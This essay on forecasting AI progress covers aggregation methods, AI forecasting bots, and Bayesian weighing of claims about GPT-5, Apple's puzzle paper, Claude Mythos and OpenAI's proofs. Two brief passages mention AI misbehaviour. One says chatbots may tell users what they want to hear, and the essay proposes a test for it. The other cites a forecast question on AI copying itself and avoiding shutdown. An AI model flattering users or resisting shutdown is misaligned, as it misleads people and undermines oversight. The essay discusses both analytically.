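Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce the influence of rank and personality. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi panels beat a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The panels beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

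Taking the median limits how far one person can move a group's forecast. Suppose five people expect AI's time horizon to reach 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 hours. If the last one announces 400 hours to impress investors, the mean rises from 30 to 102, but the median stays at 30. But if all five subtract 10 hours from their forecasts to avoid looking gullible, the median falls by 10.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of a large crowd. If each of n forecasters typically misses by σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average typically misses by

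σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If 100 people each miss by 20 points, the average of their forecasts misses by about 2 points when their errors are independent and about 14 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, adding more people hardly helps. AI forecasters read the same papers and try the same systems, so their errors are probably quite strongly correlated.

### Opponents who work together

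In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one with 22 people and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group, made up of experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Neither group moved much toward the other's view. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

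The discussions revealed that the groups disagreed less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, so part of the dispute was about timing. The method helped people understand their disagreement but didn't show who was right. It may work better for capability forecasts, because a benchmark score can settle an argument within a year.

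### Predicting other forecasters

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored against the outcome for decades. Karger and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring, which instead rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, it should do so too. On questions with known outcomes, forecasts made this way were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method for its long-range questions.

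Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's median risks rewarding shared error. If that median is m, a forecaster who says q might receive a penalty of (q − m)², which doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 20% but expects the others to say 5% does best by saying 5%. If everyone thinks the others distrust hype, they may all give low forecasts and receive excellent scores. An outside check, such as some short-range questions scored against real outcomes, would reveal part of the problem.

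### AI forecasters

AI systems don't have careers or friends to lose, so using them to forecast might seem to avoid social pressure. They have also become very good at forecasting. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. It gives the bots a score of 100 × ln(b / h) on each question, where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the professionals gave. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

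In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, so they gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average of −1.25 for spring 2026, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions. Wilson reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

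These tournaments cover subjects from elections to gasoline prices, so they don't show that bots are good at forecasting AI capability. Some bots may also be copying human judgment. *The copier line* compared 527 entries in the ForecastBench benchmark with market prices on the same questions. It found that 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A bot that copies a price also copies any bias in it. Metaculus reduces this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

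AI systems can also pick up social bias from their training text, which includes sales pitches, scornful columns, and forecasts that people adjusted to suit an audience. Companies then train chatbots partly on users' approval, which can teach the chatbots to agree with users. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander writes that a chatbot asked for its opinion may, at worst, work out the user's view from earlier chats and repeat it. Researchers could test for this by asking one system the same question about AI progress after a conversation with an enthusiast and after one with a skeptic. Any consistent difference would show that the system was adjusting its forecast to its audience.

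Instructions can also pass forecasters' habits on to bots. Metaculus tells its own bots in its standard prompt that they are interviewing for a job as a professional forecaster, and that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The advice is sensible on a site where about 70% of yes-or-no questions end in "no", but it could produce forecasts that are much too low for a benchmark whose scores are rising quickly.

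Training bots on settled questions with a proper scoring rule should make their forecasts less biased toward what people want to hear, because only accuracy is rewarded. It won't make the bots' errors independent, since many bots use the same few models. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 against the professionals, better than the top bot's −4.5. Larger teams did worse, and it seems that adding weaker bots hurt more than it helped. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

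People may also ignore a machine's forecast when they dislike it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that these systems weren't good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad, but he may be right, since the systems' record comes mostly from short-range questions.

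### Honest forecasts can share the same mistake

The 2022 tournament combined several of these methods. It rewarded accuracy on short-range questions, recruited people with excellent forecasting records, had them argue in teams, and took the median of their forecasts. The superforecasters still gave the four AI outcomes an average chance of 9.7%. Even if fear of looking gullible had lowered each forecast by 10 percentage points, the average without it would have been only about 20%.

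A proper scoring rule gets forecasters to announce what they believe, but it does much less to make those beliefs accurate, beyond giving them a reason to do more research. Superforecasters who thought that AI would improve slowly at mathematics had every incentive to say so, and discussing it with people who shared that assumption could make them more confident. To correct the mistake, they needed better evidence about the systems or a record of earlier forecasts that had failed.

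## Judging a new claim of a capability jump

When a company announces a leap in AI capability, forecasters often have to respond within days, while promoters and critics are at their loudest. A forecaster who has settled on a procedure beforehand has less room to choose whichever reading the audience would like. This one has six steps:

1. Write down the forecast held before the news, and define a jump. For example, it could mean a score that the existing trend would have taken at least six more months to reach.
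2. Separate what someone measured from what people said about it.
3. Weigh each source by asking how likely it would be to say the same thing if there were no jump.
4. Compare the result with the trend and not with the last headline, using log-odds for benchmark scores, as explained earlier.
5. Look for a test by someone who neither built the system nor gains from the result.
6. Record the new estimate, the reason for it and a date to review it.

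### Weighing what people say

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a rumored jump is real. The company then announces it, a habitual critic dismisses it, and the system passes an independent test. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| News | Probability if the jump is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the jump is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
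| The company announces a jump | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The critic dismisses it | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 24% |
| The system passes an independent test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 72% |

To get the last column, turn the 20% into odds of 0.25 and multiply by each likelihood ratio in turn:

0.25 × 1.5 × 0.84 × 8 ≈ 2.5

Odds of about 2.5 to 1 are a chance of about 72%. The test moved the estimate by 48 percentage points. The company and the critic together moved it by only 4, because people who would say much the same thing whether or not the jump was real provide little evidence about it.

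The contrarian described earlier drops from 20% to 15% on hearing an enthusiast. By the same arithmetic, to drop that far after a company's boast, the contrarian would have to believe that the company is about 1.4 times as likely to boast when it has nothing as when it has something. That may be true of a few desperate companies.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources are independent once we know whether the jump is real. This requires that the critic isn't reacting to the announcement itself and that the testers don't rely on the company's figures. The assumption often fails. If five employees repeat their company's announcement and a reader counts all six statements separately, the estimate rises from 20% to 74%, higher than it was after the independent test. If the employees add no evidence of their own, the estimate should stay at 27%, where it was after the announcement alone.

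Statements against interest count for more because they are rarer. In the example, the critic has a 0.2 chance of being impressed if the jump is real and a 0.05 chance if it isn't, so the critic's praise has a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the estimate from 27% to 60%. The critic's dismissal lowered it only to 24%. If the company had said that its new system was only a modest improvement, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, and the estimate would have fallen from 20% to 6%. But as the case of Yann LeCun showed, someone who seems to speak against their own interest may have another, less visible one.

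### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom has a website that tracks the hundreds of math problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

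Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized.

Weil's post misled people who took it to mean that GPT-5 had done original mathematics. The second step would have helped most, because a problem "listed as open" on a website may not be "previously unsolved". The colleagues who repeated the claim added almost no evidence. Neither did Demis Hassabis when he called the episode "embarrassing", since he runs a rival company and might have said so about any stumble. Bloom's correction deserved far more weight, because anyone could look up the papers and because Bloom also praised GPT-5's ability to search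 the literature, which someone out to belittle it would probably not have done.

Some people then overcorrected. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), a Bloomberg column, described OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines as "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was good evidence that OpenAI's staff announced things carelessly, but it was little evidence of what OpenAI's models could do in mathematics, because nobody had shown that GPT-5 tried to solve the ten problems itself and failed. When evidence for a capability is discredited, the estimate should return to roughly where it was before the news, not below it, so it helps to have written the earlier forecast down. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946.

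### Apple's puzzles

The procedure also works for claims that AI lacks an ability. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It used four puzzles and made each one gradually larger. In the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

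The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, though they were still under their length limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

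In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" and said the chance of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote". He acknowledged that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

The experiment measured whether a model could write out a long list of moves without tools and without a mistake. On such a task, even a small error rate makes accuracy fall steeply as the list gets longer. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because it would put the first error in about the same place regardless of the number of disks, and Claude's came at around move 40 with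 eight disks but around move 100 with ten. Still, a collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason.

The most popular rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It correctly pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. It also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they reached their output limit or ended their answers early. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials.

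The argument that the models ran out of room was weak. At Lawsen's corrected figure of ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use 64,000. Lawsen had intended the comment as "obvious satire", as quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus complained, with some justification, that enthusiasts were still sharing it as a serious refutation.

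Lawrence Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and found a better explanation for the wrong answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong answer without working it out. Chan also listed earlier claims since the 1960s that neural networks have fundamental limits, and argued that a convincing case for such limits would need strong trends or a proof, not a few toy examples.

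The skeptics were misled by a conclusion much broader than the experiment supported, and the enthusiasts by a joke. An independent test, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), did more to settle the matter. It repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. When the River Crossing puzzles were all solvable, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs, although it struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. So the limit on output length wasn't the only problem, and the Apple paper was partly right.

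Shojaee and colleagues also made concessions, dropping River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version. These changes went against the researchers' interest, so they are better evidence that the objections had some merit than anything the enthusiasts wrote. The researchers stood by their main finding, noting that models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

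The software developer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped junk. By November, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) had reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A forecaster who had recorded a modest update after the first paper and set a review date for the end of the year would have found this result more useful than the first paper's title.

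Their system asks a model for one move at a time and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves. Ordinary error correction can therefore overcome the collapse. But people had already divided the task into single moves, so the result doesn't show that a model would have divided it that way itself.

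Later evidence is still mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro solve Blocks World, another of the Apple puzzles, in close to the fewest possible moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, still finds that performance collapses sharply once a puzzle becomes long enough.

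### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organizations so they could fix their software first. Withholding a product costs money, which makes the claim look sincere, but it also attracts a lot of publicity. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an expert who said the claim "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model for themselves.

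The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The test supported the claim that Mythos was better than earlier models, but didn't establish how dangerous it was.

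Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the scores came from the companies themselves, so the index is less independent than AISI's tests.

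Whether this counts as a jump depends on the definition, so the forecaster should write that down first. If any clear lead over the trend counts, Mythos Preview qualifies, because the whole interval is above zero. If a jump means a lead of at least six months, it probably qualifies, but there is a real chance that it doesn't. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger TheZvi argued that the model didn't break the trend once one allowed for its greater size and the time since earlier models, but that being able to build larger models again was itself close to a break in the trend.

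The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

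Enthusiasts and skeptics both made mistakes by failing to separate different skills, model versions and tests. Some enthusiasts treated "a leap in cyber skills" as a single claim, so they took strong evidence about exploiting flaws as evidence about finding them too. Some skeptics argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, using results from an early version of Mythos that was about equal to it. Others compared the released version with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Asking which version had been tested, and on what, would have prevented most of this confusion.

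Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours made an alarmed video about Mythos a few days after the model's announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%. That estimate made his own video look worse, so it is stronger evidence of overstatement than the same figure from a habitual critic.

### OpenAI's October mathematics release

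A proof is unusual evidence because others can check it without trusting whoever produced it. This mattered when OpenAI released its results on 372 open problems in October 2026, because a forecaster who remembered the Erdős blunder had good reason to give the company's announcement little weight. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even nearly optimal answers to many optimization problems are extremely hard to find. Aaronson noted that this proof and some of the others came with certificates from the proof checker Lean.

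Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct proof has a 90% chance of getting such a certificate and a faulty one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The likelihood ratio is 9,000, which would raise even a 20% estimate to 99.96%, so the company's reputation would hardly affect the result.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected the next day that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure, the model's design and training, or how often it failed. He thought the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. His openness to the first possibility deserves some weight, given his reputation.

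His objection is sound, but it concerns a different claim. OpenAI's model solved 74% of the problems it attempted if it attempted 500, and under 4% if it attempted 10,000. That difference matters a great deal for judging how reliable the system is, or whether it will do as well in law or medicine. But we can judge a forecast about whether AI would solve major open problems by 2026 without knowing the number of attempts, because the proofs exist either way.

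Aaronson replied to doubters that mathematicians who came to understand the new ideas would find further uses for them, some practical. He also admitted that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She told him the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help, but that there was "a lot for us to learn" from it. OpenAI's model had just reached her main goal before she did, so her praise is more informative than praise from an AI company's fans. It isn't entirely against her interest, though, since she had always believed the conjecture was true.

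A commenter on Marcus's essay dismissed OpenAI's release of the proofs as "AI slop", judging them by their source and by how OpenAI had published them. Checking for Lean certificates would have helped. Enthusiasts who concluded from the release that AI would soon be equally good at everything made the opposite mistake. They needed to separate what OpenAI had shown from what people hoped it meant.

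A careful forecaster would have recorded two updates that week, a very large one about mathematics and a much smaller one about other fields. They would also have set a date to review the second update a few months later, when OpenAI might have published the model's failure rate or outsiders might have tested it on work that no proof checker can grade.
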